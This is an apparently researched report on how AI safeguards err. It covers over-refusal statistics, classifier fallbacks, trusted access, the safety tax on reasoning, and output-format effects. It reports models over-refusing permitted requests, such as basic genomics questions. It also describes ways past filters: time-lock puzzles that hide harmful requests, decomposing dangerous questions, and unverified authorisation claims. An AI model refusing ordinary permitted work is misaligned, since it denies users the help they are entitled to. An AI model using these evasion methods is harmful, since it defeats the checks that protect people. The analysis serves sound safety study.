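Responding to flagged requests with something milder than a block leaves the number of false alarms unchanged but reduces the harm each one does to users. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 as its most capable generally available model. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. If users find that answer 80% as valuable as Fable's, they lose as much value from 1,000 false alarms as from 200 outright blocks. The developer can then tolerate the extra false alarms from a stricter threshold, provided that the weaker model gives attackers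 little help.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but the API refused them unless the customer had turned on this fallback.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Researchers usually measure overblocking with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, a routine computing task. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 such prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. A newer test set in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs each harmless prompt with a harmful one that shares its key element, so a model that reacts only to that element gets one of each pair wrong.

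*OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger. It generated 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, removed duplicates and rewrote each remaining prompt into five new ones. It kept the roughly 80,000 that an automatic moderator classified as safe. No person checked most of these labels, so some refusals counted as errors may be reasonable. A subset called Hard-1K contains about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on it are partly a result of how the prompts were chosen.

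Among early chatbots, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of the prompts in the full set and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. In 2026, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found refusal rates between 0.26% and 40.70% across 21 models. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's comparison, separate filters varied even more on the hardest prompts.

*OVERT* (2025) similarly tests how often image generators refuse harmless prompts and how often they respond safely to harmful ones. It found overblocking in many categories. The safer image models tended to refuse more harmless prompts, whereas the audit of 21 language models found almost no relation between the two rates (a correlation of −0.03). The image result comes from a curve fitted to only a few models. It could also reflect image generators' heavier reliance on prompt filters, since making a filter stricter raises both rates.

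### From test prompts to real traffic

A model can refuse many borderline prompts and still refuse very few requests overall. For example, if 1% of permitted requests resemble the prompts in OR-Bench, and a model refuses 10% of those and no others, its refusal rate is 10% on the benchmark but 0.1% on permitted requests in real use. The benchmark rate is closer to what a toxicologist would experience, and the overall rate is closer to what most users would.

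Block rates also depend on whether they are measured per request or per session. Anthropic's newest published classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so a low rate per request can produce a much higher rate per session. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, a session of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one trigger. The two systems also covered different subjects, so comparing these figures cannot show how much stricter Fable's safeguards were.

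Anthropic also tests how often its models themselves refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The company ran each test once without a system prompt (a product's standing instructions to the model) and once with the one from its website, claude.ai. A response to a harmful request counts as safe if it does not facilitate the harm.

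| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | Safe responses to harmful requests, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

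The website's instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. With them, Fable 5.1's unsafe responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47% of harmful requests, but it refused about one harmless request in 300. This is a good tradeoff on the test, but harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones in real use. Stricter models aren't always safer, since on the website Sonnet 5 refused more harmless requests than Fable 5.1 and also gave more unsafe responses.

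Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that guard the models in production. Fable 5 almost never refused a harmless request by itself, but users soon complained of frequent interruptions, so the classifiers probably caused most of the overblocking. The 0.01% in the table is a very misleading guide to what users experienced.

The test set also changes over time. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported a refusal rate of 0.08% for Opus 4.1 in 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a review of a later system card, gives a rate of 0.13% for the same model, from Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.5, which refused 0.23%. Most of Opus 4.5's refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. The difference between the two figures for Opus 4.1 is within the margin of error, but it is as large as some of the differences between models in such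 tables.

### What users get when a safeguard is wrong

A trained model that refuses too much often reacts to the wording of a request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found many wrongful refusals of prompts about persuasion, political disagreement and other sensitive topics. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to create a website because the site would feature "debatable content". But a model can explain its objection, answer the harmless part or accept a clarification. According to the review of Opus 4.5, users can often talk Claude out of a mistaken refusal.

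Attackers can use the same flexibility. A model that accepts a nurse's reason for asking about a lethal dose will also accept it from someone pretending to be a nurse. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

A filter usually gives the user less to work with than enforcement during generation does. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher describes leaving Codex, the company's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline. It stopped with a notice that it could not display the content and that eligible researchers could apply for special access. The researcher asked for whatever part of the response was allowed and got the same notice. When a filter wrongly blocks an agent's task, the user can lose hours of work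 rather than the single answer they would lose in a chat.

Guidance can fail without notifying the user. Safe Latent Diffusion sometimes added a bikini to a nude figure. If a service permits artistic nudity and a painter who asks for a classical nude gets a clothed one, the service has withheld permitted output without refusing the request. A benchmark that counts refusals, as OVERT does, would miss this error. The painter may also blame the model's drawing ability and never report it.

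Developers can also change text without telling users. Anthropic added measures that made Fable 5 less effective at helping to build advanced language models, and users would not see when these applied, according to a passage from the system card quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. The policy caused an outcry because researchers could not tell whether a poor answer was the model's best attempt. Willison also reported that Anthropic soon apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the measures visible.

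### Biologists and security researchers

An average over all users hides how unevenly errors affect them. If 4% of sessions concern biology or security and a classifier interrupts all of them, the average interruption rate is 4%, but the classifier interrupts a biologist asking about their work every time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives.

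Some of the affected requests were ordinary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking became a running joke, and that one user complained in August that Fable still would not explain how babies are made. In security, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These tasks are mostly defensive. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher asks whether models could find a way to recognise good intentions.

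A biologist whose request is blocked may be able to get a good answer from another model, as one small test shows. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how the blog's author and Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models about a laboratory method for removing human cells from a patient's sample so that the DNA of any microbes in it is easier to study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and Quick scored the best answers from two of the open models at 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5. One of those two answers, from DeepSeek, cost five cents, and the refusal cost about half that.

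The test covers one question, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. It does show that a user who is refused can get the information from an open model instead. The author adds that Claude's safeguards had been erratic. In a single week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a stretch of DNA of a fixed length, taught early in genomics courses) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

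Complaints like these cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because people rarely post about requests that worked. They also mix mistaken blocks with blocks that the policy required. Blocking a question about pregnancy is overblocking, since Anthropic's policy permits such questions. But the policy required blocking professional virology, because Anthropic decided that Fable should not help with research that could also serve a weapons programme. A more accurate classifier would therefore resolve only the complaint about pregnancy.

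### Nudity filters, dialects and languages

The evidence about health educators and artists consists mostly of individual cases. In one of the clearest, from 2020, Instagram's automated systems removed a Brazilian post with photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer, although the company's rules allowed nudity for that purpose. The Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, found that the system had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. A filter for generated pictures can make the same mistake if it detects nudity but not its context. The simple classifier that Park and colleagues tested was similarly weak on harmless subjects close to unsafe ones, such as medical emergencies.

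Classifiers can also learn to treat a dialect as a sign of toxicity. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators of several widely used tweet datasets had more often marked African American English as toxic. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. Annotators marked fewer tweets as offensive when they were told which dialect a tweet was in. These classifiers are much older than today's filters, but the same problem still arises when a filter learns from labels made by people who misread the text.

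Published figures often don't show how often permitted requests are blocked in languages other than English. Anthropic's refusal rates combine results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% of harmless prompts on claude.ai. If each language had the same number of prompts, that could mean 1.54% in every language, or nearly 11% in one and none in the others. Llama Guard 4 has a lower F1 score outside English, but F1 combines misses and false alarms, so speakers of other languages might be getting more wrongful blocks, less protection or both.

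### Retuned thresholds

Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards three times in its first five months.

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, with new security rules | About 60% fewer security interventions per Claude Code session |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer security blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

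If these reductions multiply, biology blocks fell to about 9% of their original level ($0.15 \times 0.6$) and security blocks to about 16% ($0.4 \times 0.4$). These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products. Blocks of all kinds fell by about 55% in the November update, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If security and biology were the only two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been security blocks.

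For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls these its safety margin. Retraining narrowed this margin by making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones.

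Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September reduction to a policy change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. Developers can always reduce complaints by forbidding less, and that may be the right choice, but the resulting drop in blocks isn't evidence of a more accurate filter.

Fewer blocks could also mean that more forbidden output gets through. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5 to an automated attacker that learned from each block. Outside testers sent more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, they obtained a working exploit by combining material from permitted requests with a weaker model's work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes this as a general weakness, since an attacker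 can split a dangerous question into innocent-looking ones. Blocking all the innocent-looking questions would stop the attack, but it would also stop most of the legitimate research.

Loosening the safeguards was partly a commercial decision. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its customers wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic defends the strict launch by saying that perfecting the classifiers first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, agrees that falling back to a weaker model 5% of the time is better than having only the weaker model, but argues that Anthropic should reduce the rate to 1% and then to 0.1%. The case for launching early works for most users, but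 the launch changed very little for virologists, who got the weaker model nearly every time.

Not every model has become more permissive. According to the notice bede.im's author received from Opus 5.5, the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. Opus 5.5 therefore blocked requests that a biologist was used to having Opus 5 answer, in the same month that Anthropic announced fewer false alarms for Fable.

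### Trusted access

The other remedy is to apply different rules to people whose identity and work the developer has checked. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable under a second name, Mythos, with looser safeguards. Security professionals can apply through its Cyber Verification Program and biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. At first, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programmes as recently expanded. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026.

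The base-rate formula shows why this can work. Suppose checking applicants reduces violations from 100 to one per million requests. The filter from the first example would then block about 1,000 permitted requests for each violation it caught, so a developer has good reason to raise the threshold for this group. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that knowing more about the user helps reduce both kinds of error, because the developer can answer the verified virologist and be stricter with everyone else.

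That reasoning depends on how well the checks work, because a verified account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one, and a stolen account would raise the rate of violations in the group where the filter is most lenient. Trusted access also doesn't help people who can't qualify. A student, an independent researcher or a small clinic may have the same question as a verified laboratory. If the developer makes the general rules stricter because professionals now have another route, the filter will block more of these users' permitted requests.

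## How much worse does permitted output become?

Enforcing a policy can also worsen the answers that the system does give.

An output filter cannot lower the quality of permitted output, because whatever it passes reaches the user unchanged. The exception is a system that sends flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Fine-tuning can affect any answer, because a model uses the same weights for every request. An update that makes bomb-making instructions less likely can also change the probabilities in a geometry proof. Guidance and constrained decoding can also intervene at any step of a harmless answer.

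### The safety tax on reasoning models

Researchers call the ability that a model loses through safety training the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

$$\mathcal{T} = \max\big(0,\ J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big),$$

where $J$ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, $\theta_0$ is its weights before safety training and $\theta$ is its weights afterward.

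In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-32B that other researchers had trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, each harmful question is followed by a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while the answers in SafeChain come after a long chain of thought. They then tested the model on competition maths (AIME 2024 and MATH500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,000 harmful questions.

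| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's scores by more than reasoning training had raised them. SafeChain lowered them by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original Qwen. Results were similar for two other reasoning models, with DirectRefusal lowering each one's GPQA score by about 15 points. One of them, LIMO, lost 8 points after SafeChain training, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

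Neither dataset contained ordinary reasoning problems, so the training did not reward the model for continuing to reason well. DeepSeek, whose R1 model inspired the experiment, trained for safety and reasoning together at this stage. The results therefore show how much damage narrow safety training can do, which may be more than a careful developer must accept.

### Reducing the tax

Huang and colleagues noticed that SafeChain training lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point. Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so they suspected that training a model on text resembling its own output harms its performance less. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model restate the reasoning and answers from three safety datasets in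 its own words, then trained it on the result. Where a restatement was rambling or included comments on the task, they kept the original text.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, restated text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, restated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

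Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. Restating the data therefore avoided much of the loss in reasoning, but a loss of 9 to 16 points remained. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning declined more when training moved the model's output further from its original distribution. For DirectRefusal, some of the improvement may have come from replacing its fixed thought with more varied ones, rather than from using the model's own style.

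They also report that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that some safety training is much longer than necessary. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by steering the model toward refusal and then having it generate all its own safety data.

Sun and colleagues train on safety and reasoning together and adjust the updates when the two conflict. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients for safety and reasoning, which determine how each goal would change the weights. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

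$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

Suppose there are only two weights, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$. The gradients have opposite signs for the first weight. The corrected safety gradient is $(0, 2)$, so the safety update changes only the second weight and leaves the first to the reasoning update. If the gradients do not conflict, the formula leaves the safety gradient unchanged.

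Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. This is the strongest evidence that the loss is avoidable, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had concluded that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. The mathematical guarantee is narrower than this result, because it holds only for small updates and only for the reasoning problems used to compute $g_r$. The method chooses the problems that conflict least with the safety gradient, to preserve more of that gradient, so it may leave out the kinds of reasoning most at risk.

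### Does a required format make reasoning worse?

Constrained decoding could also lower the quality of answers, but most research on this is about output formats rather than safety policies. The usual example is JSON, a notation that labels each part of an answer so other software can read it.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models and concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of a set of school maths problems in free text, 74.7% in JSON of any kind, and 49.3% in JSON with fields specified by the prompt. Field order explained some of the losses. When the task was to join the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer before working through the problem. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it limited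 the possible answers.

.txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal in November 2024. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, points out that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" but did not describe any tool or mention JSON. With prompts that showed the required structure, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher under the constraint on all three tasks:

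| Task | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so a four-point gain is about six questions. Such small differences make a large loss from constraints unlikely, but they don't show that constraints help. Kurt also found that the same recorded free-text answers scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% when a language model extracted the answers, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

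*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking, which excludes tokens that would break the format. Six open models averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the system also applied masking, so almost three quarters of the loss came from the prompt. Asking five models for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, also lowered their writing scores by 4 to 16 points, even when the judge saw only the plain prose.

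Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, reasoned almost as well when asked to use a particular format as they did in free text. But when masking forced GPT-5.4-nano to use XML, another labelled format, its accuracy on competition maths was 59 points lower than in free text. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of solving the problem.

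Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that requiring a format hurts a model's performance when the task already pushes the model close to its limits. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but requiring JSON cut Haiku 4.5's score from 88.7% to 52.5%. Equally detailed instructions without a required format reduced Haiku's score only to 80.7%. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens before it finished, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the usual token limit.

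Fan's result for Haiku seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model. The formats probably explain the difference. Lee and colleagues used simple structures with fields for the reasoning and the answer, while Fan also required separate fields for known values, the approach and a check of each step. Fan also found that the stronger Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME problems, but this was a difference of only seven problems out of 133.

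Letting a model reason before it formats the answer avoids most of the loss. Haiku scored 89.0% in free text, 54.3% when it reasoned and wrote JSON at the same time, and 82.0% when it reasoned freely and then converted its solution to JSON. Lee and colleagues found that adding a separate formatting pass improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, although it roughly doubled the number of tokens. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid the second pass by applying the constraint only after the model produces a trigger token.

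Much of the same team returned to the question with a proof in *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer and $Z_t$ the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. Masking gives the correct answer the probability

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*),$$

because no $Z_t$ can exceed 1. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and the mask removes wrong tokens with a total probability of 0.2 at one step, its probability rises to $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. This is compatible with the distortion that masking causes, since the probability taken from forbidden answers can go disproportionately to poor permitted ones.

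A mask that required exactly four letters raised the accuracy of six Qwen models on the last-letter task by 2.8 to 5.8 points when the answer was plain text. The prompt and the reasoning were the same with and without the mask.

The proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same and that the correct answer obeys the rule. The first assumption fails if the constraint also applies to the reasoning, as it did in Lee and colleagues' single-pass tests. The second can fail under a content policy. For example, a ban on the word "bleach" also blocks a correct warning that uses it.

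### What the image scores measure

Researchers usually judge image quality with three automatic scores:

- **FID**, the statistical distance from real photographs (lower is better), ignores the prompts, so it would not change if a model swapped all its pictures of cats and dogs.
- **CLIP score** measures how well each picture matches its prompt according to CLIP, and higher is better. It can miss details that CLIP does not recognise, and an ugly picture of the right subject may still score well.
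- **LPIPS** uses a neural network to compare a picture with a reference picture (lower is better), so what it reveals depends on the reference.

Yu and Moon compared each picture with the one made without guidance. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng and colleagues instead compared it with a photograph whose caption served as the prompt. Any generated picture will differ greatly from that photograph, so safeguards barely affect the score. The table shows Meng and colleagues' results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on captions of everyday scenes.

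| Method | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31.28 | 0.756 | 25.2 |
| Safety checker | 30.21 | 0.757 | 26.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 29.10 | 0.770 | 36.5 |
| ESD | 30.41 | 0.757 | 24.6 |
| SafeGen | 30.61 | 0.764 | 30.0 |
| SafePatch | 31.46 | 0.756 | 24.9 |

One quality score can improve while another worsens. ESD, which erases concepts by fine-tuning, slightly improved FID but made pictures match their prompts less closely. The safety checker cannot change a picture that it passes, but it also appears to reduce quality, probably because the averages include harmless pictures that it replaced with black images.

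An average over everyday scenes can also hide serious damage to a few subjects. If erasure lowered the CLIP score by 10 points on 1% of prompts, the average would fall by only 0.1, less than the difference between SafePatch and the unprotected model.

### Side effects of erasing a concept

In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) looked for damage to harmless concepts close to the erased ones. Some erasure methods make the model treat a forbidden prompt as if it were empty. If the model represents "violence" and "slicing meat" in similar ways, erasing "violence" may also weaken its response to "slicing meat".

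The researchers used a language model to generate ten harmless but related phrases for each of the seven categories in I2P, such as "gut-wrenching laughter" and "shooting for the stars". They measured how much closer erasure moved each concept to unconditioned output, which the model produces without a prompt. They compared pictures for UCE and Receler, which edit the image network, and prompt vectors for SafeCLIP, which retrains the text encoder.

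| Method | Average shift, erased concepts | Average shift, related harmless concepts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 18.3% | 13.5% |
| Receler | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 16.6% | 17.5% |

With Receler and SafeCLIP, the harmless concepts moved slightly more than the forbidden ones. Vice and colleagues report shifts of up to 32% for harmless concepts, although the highest average for any category was 22.5%. When they asked the SafeCLIP version for a picture of a chef slicing meat, the knife and the meat were often missing.

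These averages include no unrelated phrases for comparison, so they don't show whether the damage is limited to related concepts. Many of the test phrases are figures of speech, which are harder to draw than ordinary objects. Meng et al. cite two 2025 studies of erasure's side effects (Amara et al.; Saha et al.) as evidence that diffusion models entangle safe and unsafe concepts.

When a detector flags a prompt, Vice and colleagues' method runs two denoising processes, one for the prompt and one for a safe description such as "full clothing", and combines them. At its strongest setting, which gives the safe description 95% of the weight, the method cut inappropriate images on I2P from 48.9% to 12.8%. They assign it zero disruption because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and does not correct safe prompts. But at that setting, a harmless prompt that the detector flagged by mistake could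 produce a very different picture.

### Moving the correction outside the model

SafePatch is a separate module, so it also leaves the original model unedited. Its output passes through layers that start at zero, so it has no effect when training begins and gradually learns to intervene. Meng and colleagues also trained versions for two other models. On SDXL, the share of unsafe images on I2P fell from 12.4% to 0.8%, while the CLIP score fell only slightly, from 34.58 to 34.35.

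Meng and colleagues conclude that SafePatch causes no noticeable loss of quality, and the scores for everyday scenes support this. However, the module can alter any picture, and harmless ones stay the same only if it has learned to leave them alone. Meng and colleagues did not measure its effect on harmless concepts close to forbidden ones, where Vice and colleagues found the damage from erasure. SafePatch also needs more computation, because the module is a copy of about half the image network and runs at every step.

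The table below lists the measured losses. A dash means none of these studies measured that kind of loss for the method. The image scores come from Meng and colleagues' test, in which the unprotected model had a CLIP score of 31.3 and an FID of 25.2.

| Method | Change in reasoning accuracy | CLIP score | FID | Shift in related harmless concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning, s1.1-32B | −7 to −31 points | – | – | – |
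| Refusal fine-tuning on restated data, s1.1-7B | −9 to −16 points | – | – | – |
| Asking for a format, six open models | −4 points on average | – | – | – |
| Adding masking to the same prompt | −2 points on average (Lee and colleagues); +3 to +6 when only the answer is masked (*Constrained Decoding*) | – | – | – |
| Concept erasure | – | 30.4 (ESD) | 24.6 (ESD) | 13.5% to 17.5% on average (UCE, Receler, SafeCLIP) |
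| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | – | 29.1 | 36.5 | – |
| SafePatch | – | 31.5 | 24.9 | – |
| Safety checker, probably counting blocked pictures | – | 30.2 | 26.0 | – |

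## Can any filter or trained model be guaranteed to enforce a policy?

Every kind of trained model and classifier described so far has let some forbidden output through. Better engineering can reduce these failures, but several mathematical results show that nobody can eliminate them under certain assumptions. How much these results matter in practice depends on whether real systems meet those assumptions.

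### Prompt filters weaker than the model

Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, no prompt filter can reliably block harmful prompts without also blocking harmless ones if it has much less computing power than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. These puzzles are quick to make, but solving one takes a set amount of computation, and running many processors in parallel doesn't substantially speed it up.

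The puzzle in the proof uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, and picks a starting number $r$. The solution is

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

the result of squaring $r$ a total of $t$ times and keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The maker can use a shortcut, which is to replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. Other people do not know $p$ and $q$, so they have to do the squarings one after another.

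For example, let $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 77$. A solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use much larger numbers. Nobody has proved that solvers lack a shortcut, but decades of cryptographic experience support the assumption.

The argument then has four steps:

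1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle. To anyone who hasn't solved it, the result looks like random bits.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts needs random bits to choose its words. If it uses the puzzle's bits, it still writes an ordinary-looking prompt.
3. The model works out from the words which bits the program used, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.
4. A filter that could tell this prompt from a harmless one could also tell the puzzle from random bits without doing the work of solving it, which contradicts the assumption.

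No ordinary chatbot is known to carry out the third step. Ball and colleagues designed the model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They argue that an outside party who cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works on any model, so one counterexample is enough. The argument is persuasive for a regulator who has to filter an untrusted company's model. The result is less worrying for a developer who trained the model and can also teach it to refuse a request after decoding it.

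The theorem shows that some models defeat every filter much weaker than themselves, not that all models do. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates this result by describing it as applying to any system protected by filters.

The filter also has to be much weaker than the model. If the puzzle takes about $t$ steps to solve, the formal theorem covers filters that run for fewer than roughly $t^{\epsilon}$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is an unspecified number below 1. If $\epsilon$ were 0.9 and the puzzle took $10^{12}$ steps, the theorem would cover filters that used up to about 6% of that computation, but not a filter that used a quarter as much computation as the model.

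Two other versions of the theorem cover filters more powerful than the model, but both require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, anyone can use the model's public key to encrypt a request that only the model can decrypt.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, extends the main proof to time-lock puzzles in general. The proof therefore no longer depends on the repeated-squaring puzzle, which a quantum computer could break. The paper also reports small experiments in which harmful prompts usually got past two open filters more easily when disguised. These experiments show that the filters were weak but don't test the theorem, because the disguises took very little computation to undo and the filters also missed many undisguised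 prompts.

### Output filters and filters that rewrite

Ball and colleagues prove that harmful answers can get past an output filter even when it uses more computation than the model and reads both the prompt and the answer. Their proof uses an unusual definition of harm. The model hides a puzzle in the random choices behind an ordinary-looking answer, and a "harmfulness oracle" solves the puzzle to determine whether the answer is harmful. The oracle represents the answer's eventual effects on the world, so it can take far longer than any filter.

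The theorem therefore applies to harm that is very hard to foresee. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Readable instructions for making a toxin are closer to the easy case, because a classifier can read the same text as the user.

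A filter can also rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it, as SafeGuider does when it removes words from a request for an image. Ball and colleagues connect the limits of rewriting to watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text that only someone with the right key can detect. If a watermark survives certain edits, such as replacing words with synonyms, an attacker could put it in an innocent-looking prompt, and a model with the same key could respond to it with harmful output. A filter limited to those edits could not remove the watermark. It also could not reject only the marked prompts, because it could not distinguish them from unmarked ones without the key.

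This again requires a model that cooperates with the attacker, as well as a watermark that survives whatever the filter does. No known watermark survives every edit, so a filter that completely rephrased each request might avoid the problem, but it could also change what honest users asked for.

### Disguised meanings and harmless parts

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about a text's form, such as a list of banned slurs, from rules about its meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crimes. It gives three reasons why a filter cannot fully enforce rules about meaning.

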